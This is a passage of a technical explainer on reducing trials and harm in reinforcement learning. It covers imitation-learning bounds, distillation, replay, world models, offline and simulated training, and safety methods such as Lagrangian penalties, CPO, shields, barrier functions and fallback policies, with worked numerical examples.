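For more than a decade, the squared growth was the standard reason to prefer DAgger to plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is not inevitable. They train the copy to maximise the log-probability of the expert's actions, which language models do anyway. Adding up log-probabilities over an episode gives the log-probability of the whole episode, so each demonstration acts as a single labelled example, however long it is. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the shortfall in return is at most about

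R · log|Π| / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate policies and R the highest possible return. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is about 1.4% of R, ignoring constants. The older analysis multiplied this figure by the number of steps, H, so for 100 steps its bound was larger than R and gave no guarantee.

If each step can earn a reward, R grows with H, but the total is then proportional to the length rather than to its square. Foster and colleagues also prove that DAgger can't do better without further assumptions. Avoiding the square requires one rule that covers all steps. When every step needs its own rule, the total still grows with the square of the length, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no method can avoid this, even one that can question the expert.

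Robots pose a different problem because their actions are continuous. A policy that imitates an expert can match a choice between left and right exactly, but it always gets a steering angle slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some tasks these small errors grow exponentially with the length of the episode. An error that grows by 5% per step is 131 times as large after 100 steps. This can happen even in a stable physical system, where disturbances die out on their own. In a simulation of one such system, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

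The proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state. Two popular techniques fall outside it, and both reduced the errors in the simulation. One is action chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions in a row before it observes the state again. The other is a diffusion policy, which draws its actions from a more complicated probability distribution. Demonstrations that cover a wide spread of situations also help, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and deliberately varied data. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the physical system is unstable, no method can avoid exponential growth in error using the expert's recordings alone. These results describe worst cases, and errors don't always grow this way in practice. When Foster and colleagues copied a simulated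 walking robot, whose actions are also continuous, the copy's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the walk.

Imperfect experts are another reason to collect corrections. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that makes a random mistake with probability η at each step, and a learner that wants to do as well as the expert would without mistakes. If η is 10%, only one 100-step demonstration in about 38,000 is free of mistakes. To come within ε of the clean expert, the learner needs about this many episodes:

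from recordings: log|Π| / (ε(1 − η)ᴴ⁺²)

with labels on its own states: H² · log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

For ε = 0.1 and η = 10%, learning from recordings takes slightly fewer episodes than learning from corrections at 100 steps, but about 3,500 times as many at 200 steps. Both formulas leave out constants. Copying recordings can be enough for short tasks with a careful expert. The case for corrections gets stronger with longer tasks, continuous actions and less reliable experts.

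### Feedback on every step

If neither copying nor pretraining is enough, the designer can reward progress as well as success. An arm that is rewarded for each correct move tries each wrong option at most once. It therefore bends at most one latch, and half the time it bends none, because it finds the right third move before trying the damaging one.

Rewards for progress can go wrong if progress can be repeated. Suppose the arm earns a point whenever the bolt moves forward a notch. If it can also push the bolt back, it can earn points forever without opening the latch. The designer can prevent this by choosing a progress score Φ for every state and paying out its change at each step:

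γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, these extra rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. If the designer sets the score Φ to zero at the end of every episode, the total is the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so the extra rewards guide the learner without changing which policy is best. A misleading score can still slow learning by drawing the learner into dead ends.

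For language models, a stronger model can provide the feedback. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model then scores every token of it with

log π_teacher(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_student(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the token and sₜ the text before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the score is −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. This is close to DAgger, since the student produces the situations and the teacher comments on them.

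Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* is the source of several widely repeated savings. The original experiments measure computing, and they use different baselines.

| Experiment | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 models, mathematics | 10 times fewer GPU hours | Reinforcement learning |
| Thinking Machines, 60% to 70% on AIME'24 | 9 to 30 times less computing | Supervised training on 2 million problems |
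| Thinking Machines, copying a trained model | 50 to 100 times less computing | Reinforcement learning |

In the Qwen3 report, distillation took 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and the distilled model scored higher, at 74.4% against 67.6%. The 1,800 hours don't include training the larger teacher model.

The saving of 9 to 30 times is relative to a supervised run, not to reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines never carried out that run but extrapolated it from a smaller one. The saving is 9 times if the teacher's written solutions are already available and 30 times if someone has to generate them. The distilled model itself made about 300,000 attempts, four for each of 77,000 problems.

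The largest saving comes from the cleanest comparison. Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Shorter answers and smaller batches accounted for part of the remaining saving. Using smaller batches and a seventh of the updates implies at least seven times fewer attempts. However, producing the teacher required the full reinforcement learning run, so the first model of its kind takes more attempts this way. Only further models that learn from the same teacher need fewer.

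A model can also act as its own teacher. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model reviews a finished attempt and writes a few lines of advice. With that advice added to the problem, the same model then scores the tokens it wrote without the advice. This took about 3.8 times less computing than a standard reinforcement learning method, and that figure is a better guide for someone without a strong teacher. The coding company Cursor trains its Composer 2.5 model with a form of self-distillation, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

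Distillation fails where the teacher's judgement is poor, because the student learns to agree with the teacher rather than to succeed. It also can't teach an approach that the student never tries, so in most of its experiments Thinking Machines first trained the student on examples. A student that uses real tools can still cause harm while it learns, because it is acting. But the teacher can score an attempt before it is finished, so a developer can cut attempts short and limit what the student does.

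### Replaying old data

Off-policy methods can learn more from each trial by reusing it. They save each interaction in a replay buffer and train on random samples from the buffer, so one interaction can contribute to many updates. The replay ratio is the number of updates per new interaction. The BBF agent, for example, scores higher on the Atari 100k benchmark with a replay ratio of eight than with two.

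Training more often on stored interactions takes more computing, and eventually it stops helping. A learner that trains too often on a small set of early interactions fits their random quirks as well as their useful patterns, and errors in its value estimates feed into further estimates without new data to correct them. Networks trained this way can also lose some of their ability to learn from later data. BBF therefore periodically resets part of its network and relearns from the stored interactions.

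Replay reduces unsafe trials because the learner needs fewer interactions overall and can train on the record of one bent latch a thousand times instead of bending more latches. But frequent updates change the policy faster than anyone can check it. Dong and colleagues found that updating after every interaction is the most sample-efficient choice, given enough computing power, but note that updating after each episode or large batch can fit safety requirements better.

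### Practising in a learned model

Replay can only repeat what happened. A world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do, lets the learner practise things it hasn't tried. The Dreamer family of methods works in a loop:

1. The learner acts in the real environment and stores the results.
2. A network learns to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, and to predict from this list and an action what the next list and the reward will be.
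3. Starting from stored situations, the learner lets its policy act inside these predictions for a limited number of steps.
4. It updates its policy and its value estimates on these imagined episodes, then returns to the real environment.

EfficientZero also predicts in this compressed form but uses the predictions to plan. Before each move, it tries out several sequences of actions in the model and compares their predicted rewards and values. It then trains its policy to choose the actions that the search rated best. It can repeat the search on old situations after the model improves, which gives the stored data better labels. A world model doesn't guarantee better efficiency, though. On Atari 100k, EfficientZero V2 has a higher mean score than BBF, which has no world model, but DyMoDreamer, which does have one, has a lower mean score than BBF.

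*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) trains a robot policy to imitate demonstrations, then improves it by reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model, so that the robot's actions better match the planned visual outcome. Over four real tasks, the average success rate rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, compared with 61.4% for the best competing model.

Imagined episodes go wrong when small prediction errors add up. If each predicted step has a 98% chance of being right, a sequence of 15 steps has a 74% chance of being entirely right, but a sequence of 100 steps has only a 13% chance. Imagined sequences are therefore usually short. Training also selects actions for their high predicted rewards, so it favours actions whose results the model overestimates. Trials in the real environment expose these errors, but the learner may do damage during them.

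A robot can try out plans in a learned model without harming anyone. If the model also predicts harm, the robot can reject a dangerous plan before trying it in the real world. This works only for hazards that the model's training data cover. If no stored episode contains a bent latch, nothing in the data would lead the model to predict one.

### Learning from a log

Many organisations have records of past operations, such as machine logs or patient histories. Offline reinforcement learning can learn a policy from these records without new trials. Unlike imitation learning, it can use rewards to favour the better decisions in the records, and it can combine a good beginning from one episode with a good ending from another.

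Learning from a log typically goes wrong on actions that the log lacks. Suppose a log shows that operators opened thousands of latches with the five slow moves, for a return of 1 each time, and that nobody ever pulled the lever. The network still outputs a value for pulling the lever, because it outputs one for every action. If that value happens to be 1.1, the policy will pull the lever every time.

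Such overestimates are typical when there are many options. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimate of each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Q-learning selects the highest of the ten estimates, which is about 1.5 on average. A learner with access to the environment would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't, so it passes the error on to its estimates for earlier states.

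Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the behaviour in the log or lower the estimated values of rare actions. This makes them safer but limits how far they can improve on the people or systems that produced the log. A log made only by an expert is especially limiting. Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential lower bound for copying an expert also applies to offline reinforcement learning, since both learn only from states the expert visited.

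Logged data is limited for testing a new policy, just as it is for training one. The owner can use the log to test the policy only where the policy chooses the same actions that were taken in the past, and when episodes are long, very little of the log meets that condition. The first real episode is therefore still a trial, and the owner should plan for it as one.

### Moving trials into a simulator

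In a simulator, a learner can make as many mistakes as it needs to without causing real harm. *Z-1* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on public demonstrations of 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, then let it practise in the simulator by reinforcement learning. The average success rate rose from 67.4% to 80.6%. These scores come from the same simulator, so they don't measure how well the model would do in a real kitchen.

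The gap between simulator and world matters more in longer tasks. Suppose that at each step the simulator's outcome probabilities differ from the real ones by at most δ, in the sense that a simulated and a real episode can stay identical through that step with probability at least 1 − δ. Over H steps, the probability that they come apart is at most

H · δ

With δ = 0.1% and 100 steps per episode, a policy that never has an accident in the simulator could have one in up to 10% of real episodes. This figure depends on the simulator, so a better algorithm can't lower it.

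Developers narrow the gap between the simulator and reality by measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match. They can also vary friction, weight, lighting and camera position at random between episodes, so the policy has to work across a range of conditions. If real conditions fall within that range, the policy has a good chance of working. However, a wide range makes the policy slower and more cautious, and no range covers something the simulator leaves out, such as a child running into the room. Most teams therefore finish with some training or testing on the real system.

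### Robots that learn in minutes

Combining these methods has made training on real robots surprisingly short. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that learns from rewards while a person can take over at any time. During training, its success rate rose to 100% and the person's interventions fell to zero. A policy trained by imitation alone, using HG-DAgger and the same amount of demonstrations and corrections, had a fluctuating success rate that didn't reliably improve.

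In EXPO-FT, Dong and colleagues add a pretrained model. For each movement, the model generates several candidates, and a small network makes limited edits to them. A third network, trained on stored interactions, estimates the value of each original and edited candidate, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate. The eight tasks included flipping an egg, hitting a pool ball into a pocket and plugging in a string of lights. After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, or about 11,000 interactions, the robot succeeded in 30 out of 30 tests on every task. The 19.1 minutes exclude the demonstrations and the data used to train the pretrained model. Thirty successes in a row are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5% on any one task.

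*Res-HIL* (2026) compares a similar approach, which improves a pretrained policy using human corrections, with HIL-SERL after only 10 minutes of training. The *Res-HIL* method succeeded in 100% of tests on an easy task, fitting a peg into a hole, and in 92% on a cable task with three cameras. HIL-SERL succeeded in 90%, 30% and 10% of tests on three other tasks and in none on the two cable tasks, which it still couldn't solve with more time.

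People still had to watch the robot in all three systems. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the human corrections with automatic ones and starts from a single demonstration instead of 20. It took no longer than HIL-SERL to reach a 100% success rate on five of six tasks. But besides speeding up learning, a person watching the robot can stop it for reasons nobody programmed, so removing that person may increase the harm per trial even if the training time stays the same.

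### When fewer trials mean less harm

The total harm during training is the number of trials multiplied by the average harm per trial, so a learner that needs a tenth of the trials does less harm overall only if its average harm per trial is less than ten times as high. Faster learners may well take more risks, since they try unfamiliar actions sooner and change their policies more between trials. In the CRAX benchmark, the method with the highest reward efficiency also violated the budget most on nearly every task.

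How many accidents a method prevents also depends on which trials it removes. Suppose a learner has accidents in 10% of its first 1,000 episodes and in 0.1% of the next 9,000, for a total of 109. Stopping after 5,000 episodes halves the training but prevents only 5 accidents. Replacing the first 1,000 episodes with demonstrations prevents 100, provided the learner then starts at the lower rate, even though it shortens the training by only a tenth.

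## Limiting what the learner may try

Total harm also depends on the average harm per trial, which a developer can lower by restricting the learner. The weakest restrictions only make unsafe behaviour less rewarding. The strongest replace a dangerous action before the learner carries it out, but this requires knowing in advance which actions are dangerous.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty on cost during training, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right size beforehand. They look for the policy that maximises

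E[return] − λ · (E[cost] − B)

where B is the cost budget and λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. After each round of training, the method compares C, the average cost per episode in that round, with the budget and changes λ to

[ λ + η · (C − B) ]₊

Here η is a fixed step size, and the brackets keep λ from falling below zero. The developer only has to supply a cost signal and a budget.

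The multiplier starts at or near zero and can rise only after a round's cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 25, the first round's cost is 5, and η is 0.02. Each round, pursuing reward raises the cost by 10 and the penalty lowers it by 10λ. The left half of the table shows the results.

| Round | Cost, plain update | λ | Cost, with proportional term | Penalty in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
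| 3 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.20 | 35 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 47 | 1.01 | 37 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 43 | 1.81 | 31 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 25 | 2.00 | 26 | 1.12 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.98 | 24 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 26 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.99 |

The cost falls only when λ is above 1, which first happens in round 6. When the cost returns to within the budget in round 10, λ has reached 2, so the cost keeps falling to 3 and the learner gives up reward for more safety than the budget requires. The rounds under budget bring λ back to zero, and the cost exceeds the budget again in round 17.

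Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treat this as a control engineering problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The usual update is integral control, which reacts to the sum of past errors. They add a proportional term, which reacts to the present error, and a derivative term, which reacts to how fast the cost is changing. The right half of the table includes a proportional term, so the penalty is λ plus 0.05 times the current excess (or minus 0.05 times the current shortfall). This reduces the total excess during the first violation from 100 to 53, and afterwards the cost stays within 1 of the budget. The derivative term can slow a rising cost while it is still below the budget.

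Results differ on how much PID control helps. In the CRAX benchmark, it reduced the size of violations wherever violations occurred. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference from a plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. Belouadah and colleagues compared both methods with their own, CSPO, on nine tasks, training each for 500 rounds of 20,000 interactions. CSPO adds an immediate correction whenever the cost is over the budget, and makes the correction gentler where small changes to the policy have a large effect on cost. The table shows results for a navigation task and a running task.

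| Task | Method | Violations | Rounds to recover | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 112 | 7.1 | 21.8 |
| Point Goal | PID | 144 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Point Goal | CSPO | 66 | 3.1 | 23.8 |
| Half Cheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 26.3 | 1,841 |
| Half Cheetah | PID | 118 | 9.3 | 2,798 |
| Half Cheetah | CSPO | 40 | 8.2 | 2,008 |

PID recovered faster than the plain method on seven of the nine tasks but had more violations on seven. One likely reason for the extra violations is that a learner that stays close to the budget is often slightly above it, and a small excess counts the same as a large one. PID also earned far less reward than the plain method on all four navigation tasks. CSPO recovered faster than the plain method on every task, but even its best result included 13 violations.

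### Constrained policy optimisation

A Lagrangian method responds to a violation only after it has happened. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is instead designed to choose each update so that the next policy already meets the budget. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes CPO as the first method for constrained deep reinforcement learning to guarantee that every update nearly satisfies the constraint.

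At each update, CPO looks for the change x in the policy's parameters that solves

maximise gᵀx  subject to  c + aᵀx ≤ 0  and  xᵀHx ≤ δ

The vector g shows how the return responds to small changes in the parameters, and a shows how the cost responds. The number c is the present cost minus the budget. The matrix H measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's choices. The last condition uses H to keep the new policy close to the old one, within a region called the trust region. If no step in this region meets the budget, CPO takes the step that lowers the cost the most.

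The formula treats cost as a straight line, although the true cost is curved. Suppose the cost after a step of length x is 20 + 4x + x². The straight line 20 + 4x reaches a budget of 25 at x = 1.25, but the true cost there is 26.6. The learner also has to estimate the slopes from a limited number of episodes, all from the current policy. The approximations have the right value and slope at that policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, but nothing ensures that they are right further away.

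Smaller steps would reduce the error, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) explains that the step with a full guarantee is too small to be practical. For the larger steps it uses instead, the new policy's expected discounted cost can exceed the budget by up to

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the most that one action by the new policy is expected to change future cost, in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the settings that Belouadah and colleagues used for CPO, this is 1,400 · ε. Even an ε of 0.1 allows an excess of 140. If an interaction costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so in this case the guarantee rules out nothing.

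Some implementations add a check after each update. The method in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) shortens a proposed step until the estimated harm is acceptable. The check catches some errors, but not errors in the estimate.

CPO's final cost was above the limit of 25 on at least four of Belouadah and colleagues' nine tasks, and reached 33.3 on the worst. *Saute RL* reports costs per episode during training on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal:

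| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

CPO was hardly safer than the learner that ignored costs, and PID had a lower mean cost but a worse 99th percentile. Sauté, the paper's own method, includes the remaining budget in the state, so the policy can take fewer risks as the budget runs out. Its score on the driving task was within about 5% of the unconstrained learner's. Some episodes were still bad despite the mean cost of 0.2. If at least 99% of episodes had zero cost, the rest must have averaged 22 or more.

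Achiam describes how testing CPO in Safety Gym revealed its limits and led to the work on PID methods.

### Replacing a dangerous action

An action filter sits between the policy and the environment. It lets safe actions through and replaces dangerous ones, so it can work with almost any learning algorithm.

A *shield* is a filter computed from a model of the hazards. In the simplest case, the designer marks the unsafe states, then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked one, and repeats the second step until it marks no new states. The shield then allows only actions that lead to unmarked states. For a cart that needs three metres to stop, the marked area extends three metres back from the edge of a drop.

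*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds shields automatically from rules about which events may follow which. In all of its test scenarios, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most they learned better. A shield can help learning by leaving fewer sequences to search. If it blocks the third-move option that bends the latch, the arm never bends one and has only 768 sequences to search instead of 1,024.

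The main drawback of shielding is that it requires at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) relax this requirement by using a range for each probability in the model, which the learner can estimate from samples. They prove that their shield admits exactly those policies that are safe enough under the worst probabilities in these ranges. But collecting the samples may itself be dangerous.

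A *control barrier function* suits systems that move continuously. It is a formula φ(x) that is positive when the state x is safe and falls to zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged while φ is large and corrects them when φ gets close to zero.

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, show that such a filter needs very little information about the system. Suppose a robot's velocity is an unknown drift plus g times the control signal, with g somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. A wall stands at 10 metres, φ is the distance to the wall, and the filter acts when φ falls to 1 metre. At 9.2 metres, the robot is moving towards the wall at 0.5 metres per second, and the filter requires it to back away at 0.2 metres per second or more, so the velocity must fall by at least 0.7. Lowering the control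 signal by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 is enough for any g in this range. The filter doesn't need an estimate of the drift, because the measured velocity already includes it.

They also prove that no filter can guarantee safety from the current state alone if the drift is unknown. The filter needs at least a brief history to work out the speed. Their own guarantee requires that the controls can push the state in every direction. A vehicle with momentum doesn't meet this condition, because its pedals change its speed and only indirectly its position.

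If nobody can write down the hazards, the filter can learn them. It uses a *safety critic*, a network that predicts how much harm an action will lead to, and blocks actions whose predicted harm is too high. *ActSafe* mentions strong results with such critics in its review of earlier work, some on real robots. But a critic that starts without knowledge can't predict failures until it has been trained on examples of them, either from failures during learning or from existing data.

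A safety filter may need only a few failures to learn from. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, point out that a filter for a particular policy has to be right only about the dangerous actions that policy would otherwise choose. They tested this on a simulated hovercraft with one state variable and one control. Over 20 episodes and 196 interactions, the craft failed four times, the last in episode 15. The learned filter missed 43% of the safe combinations of state and action, but its control signals differed from the best safe ones by an average of only 2% of the control range. When the underlying policy chose actions at random, the filter had to learn almost the entire safe region.

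A learned filter may therefore also be unreliable for a policy other than the one it was trained on. A reinforcement learner's policy keeps changing during training, and if the critic underestimates how dangerous a rewarding action is, training will steer the learner towards it.

### A person who can step in

A person can recognise many dangers that nobody has put into a formula. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learner play Atari games for four hours and block actions that would lead to a catastrophe. They then trained a network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over the blocking.

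The blocker prevented all the simple catastrophes without affecting the agent's learning, but it let some of the more complicated ones through. A comparison agent without a blocker failed even on the simple kind because of *catastrophic forgetting*. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it rarely encountered them in its new data and gradually lost what it had learned. A separate blocker avoids this because it doesn't change along with the policy.

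Saunders and colleagues concluded that the scheme would not scale to harder environments because it would take too much human labour. Suppose the blocker needs 10,000 examples of dangerous actions, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the person takes a second to judge each action. The person would have to judge 10 million actions, which would take about 2,800 hours. As the learner gets safer, it tries fewer dangerous actions, so each new example takes longer to find.

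Newer robot systems learn more from each human intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the person's correction can be useful even if it isn't a good move. HIL-SERL, which learns manipulation tasks with a person standing by, stores the corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. With both methods, the operator still has to watch and decide when to take over. *UniIntervene++* has a second learned agent decide when to take over, what corrective action to take, and when to return control. A person remains as a backstop, which makes sense because the second agent is still learning.

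### Falling back on a safe policy

A filter needs something safe to do instead of the blocked action. If a safe baseline policy exists, it can simply take over. SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, lets a new policy act for as long as the baseline could still finish the episode within the budget. It works as follows:

1. The developer supplies the baseline, called the prior policy, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. It should be safe under every plausible version of the environment.
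2. Several networks learn to predict what the environment will do. Where they disagree, the method treats the prediction as uncertain.
3. Before each real action, the method estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy to the end. It adds a surcharge for uncertainty, which makes the estimate pessimistic.
4. If the cost so far plus this estimate is below the budget, the new policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the prior policy acts.
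5. After the episode, the networks train on the new data, and the new policy practises in their predictions. It gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations. An imagined episode ends wherever the prior policy would have taken over, and the new policy then receives a low estimate of what the prior would still have earned.

Suppose the budget is 25, the episode has cost 8 so far, and the networks predict a further cost of 12, plus a margin of 7 for uncertainty. The total is 27, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy acts instead of the new one. If more data later reduce the margin to 3, the total falls to 23 and the new policy can take the same action. The last step gives the new policy a reason to avoid being interrupted, but only where it can earn more reward than the prior policy.

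Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the regret after N episodes is at most about

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If Γ grows slowly, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero, so the learner doesn't stay stuck with the prior's performance.

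The proof assumes known limits on how abruptly the environment can change, and estimates of uncertainty that are never too low. The prior policy must also be at least as safe as the best policy from every state, including states it would never reach on its own. A cautious driving policy that works well at low speed may fail this condition if it has to take over at high speed in front of an obstacle. The practical version measures uncertainty by how much its networks disagree, which can give too low an estimate when they all make the same mistake.

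In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks where the prior policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong physics. Its final return matched or exceeded that of every competing method that also met the constraint. It also worked with a prior policy trained on 2 million recorded interactions, and on a balancing task that used camera images.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice the prior policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit. This is encouraging, but five runs without a violation are also consistent with a violation rate of up to 45%.

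### Two other ways to use a safe start

*ActSafe*, an earlier method from an overlapping group of researchers, separates exploration from the task. In the first stage, it considers only policies that are safe under every plausible model and runs the one whose outcome is most uncertain. As its model improves, more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to pursuing reward. Its safety guarantee covers every episode, but it doesn't guarantee the return during the first stage, which may be very poor. SOOPER avoids this by exploring and pursuing reward at the same time.

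On two small simulated tasks, *ActSafe* recorded no unsafe behaviour in ten episodes of exploration, but its final reward was lower than that of versions that didn't account for model errors. On tasks with camera images, it didn't penalise unsafe behaviour during the first 200,000 interactions, and the low levels of unsafe behaviour it reports exclude this warm-up. The warm-up was less than 5% of the data, but on a real system it could include most of the accidents.

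Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, deal with tasks that have a small number of separate states. Their method needs a baseline policy and its exact expected cost b₀. At first it runs only the baseline, for about

S² · A · H⁴ / (B − b₀)²

episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. For ten states, four actions, five steps and a baseline 1 unit below the budget, this is 250,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. With a baseline 2 units below the budget, it is 62,500. After that, the method adds a surcharge to the estimated cost of rarely tried actions, and a bonus to their estimated reward.

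| | SOOPER | *ActSafe* | DOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A policy that is safe from every state | At least one safe policy | A safe policy and its exact expected cost |
| Return while learning | Regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes | No guarantee in the first stage | As good as the baseline at first, then improving |
| Most demanding test | A real race car | Simulated robots with camera images | Small simulated tasks |

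All three guarantees concern expected cost, not the cost of each episode.

### What caution costs

The learner gets no direct evidence about an action it never takes. Suppose an action has caused one accident in 200 trials, and a shield blocks any action whose risk might be above 1%. The best estimate of this action's risk is 0.5%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is 2.4%, so the shield blocks it. The learner then gathers no more data about the action, so the limit stays at 2.4% even if the true risk is 0.1%.

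The learner can still gather evidence about situations it may not yet enter by trying similar ones that are safe. A model that has learned how a car handles at 30 kilometres an hour can partly predict how it handles at 32, and trying 32 improves its predictions for 34. SOOPER and ActSafe therefore both reward visits to uncertain but safe situations. On three navigation tasks where the only reward came at the goal, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued only reward.

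Bura and colleagues give an example of too much caution. An older method, OptPessLP, has a guarantee of the same general form as DOPE's, but in their tests it kept returning to the baseline for long stretches because its surcharge on cost discouraged almost every untried action. DOPE has the same kind of surcharge but makes optimistic assumptions about both the reward and how the environment will respond. Neither method violated the constraint in the tests, and DOPE learned much faster.

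Filters can also distort training. If the policy proposes one action and the filter carries out another, the training data should record the action that actually happened. Otherwise, the results of the filter's action are attributed to the action the policy proposed. A policy trained behind a filter may never have learned to avoid danger without it, so the filter has to stay in place after training. A developer who wants to remove the filter later should lower the policy's reward for each intervention, as RLIF does.

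### Choosing a method

The right choice depends mainly on what the developer knows beforehand and how bad one violation would be.

| Known beforehand | If a violation is cheap to repair | If a violation could injure someone |
|---|---|---|
| Only a cost signal and a budget | A Lagrangian method, with PID control or CSPO's correction | No training on the live system; use a simulator or recorded data |
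| Which actions are dangerous in which states | A shield | A shield whose model independent experts have checked |
| The distance to danger and the effect of the controls | A barrier function | A barrier function with a wide margin |
| A safe baseline policy | SOOPER, or DOPE if there are few states | The baseline alone, until a filter can check each action |
| What danger looks like to a person | A learned blocker with occasional supervision | A person who watches every action and has time to stop it |

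The fourth row is stricter than it might seem from the guarantees, because a budget per episode doesn't cap the total number of injuries. If the budget were zero, SOOPER would never let the new policy act.

Most real systems have several kinds of hazard, and a developer can treat each differently. A warehouse robot could have a barrier function that keeps it away from people, a shield that stops it from lifting loads above its limit, and a Lagrangian penalty for scratching the shelves. The penalty won't prevent every scratch early in training, but the owner can pay for the repairs.
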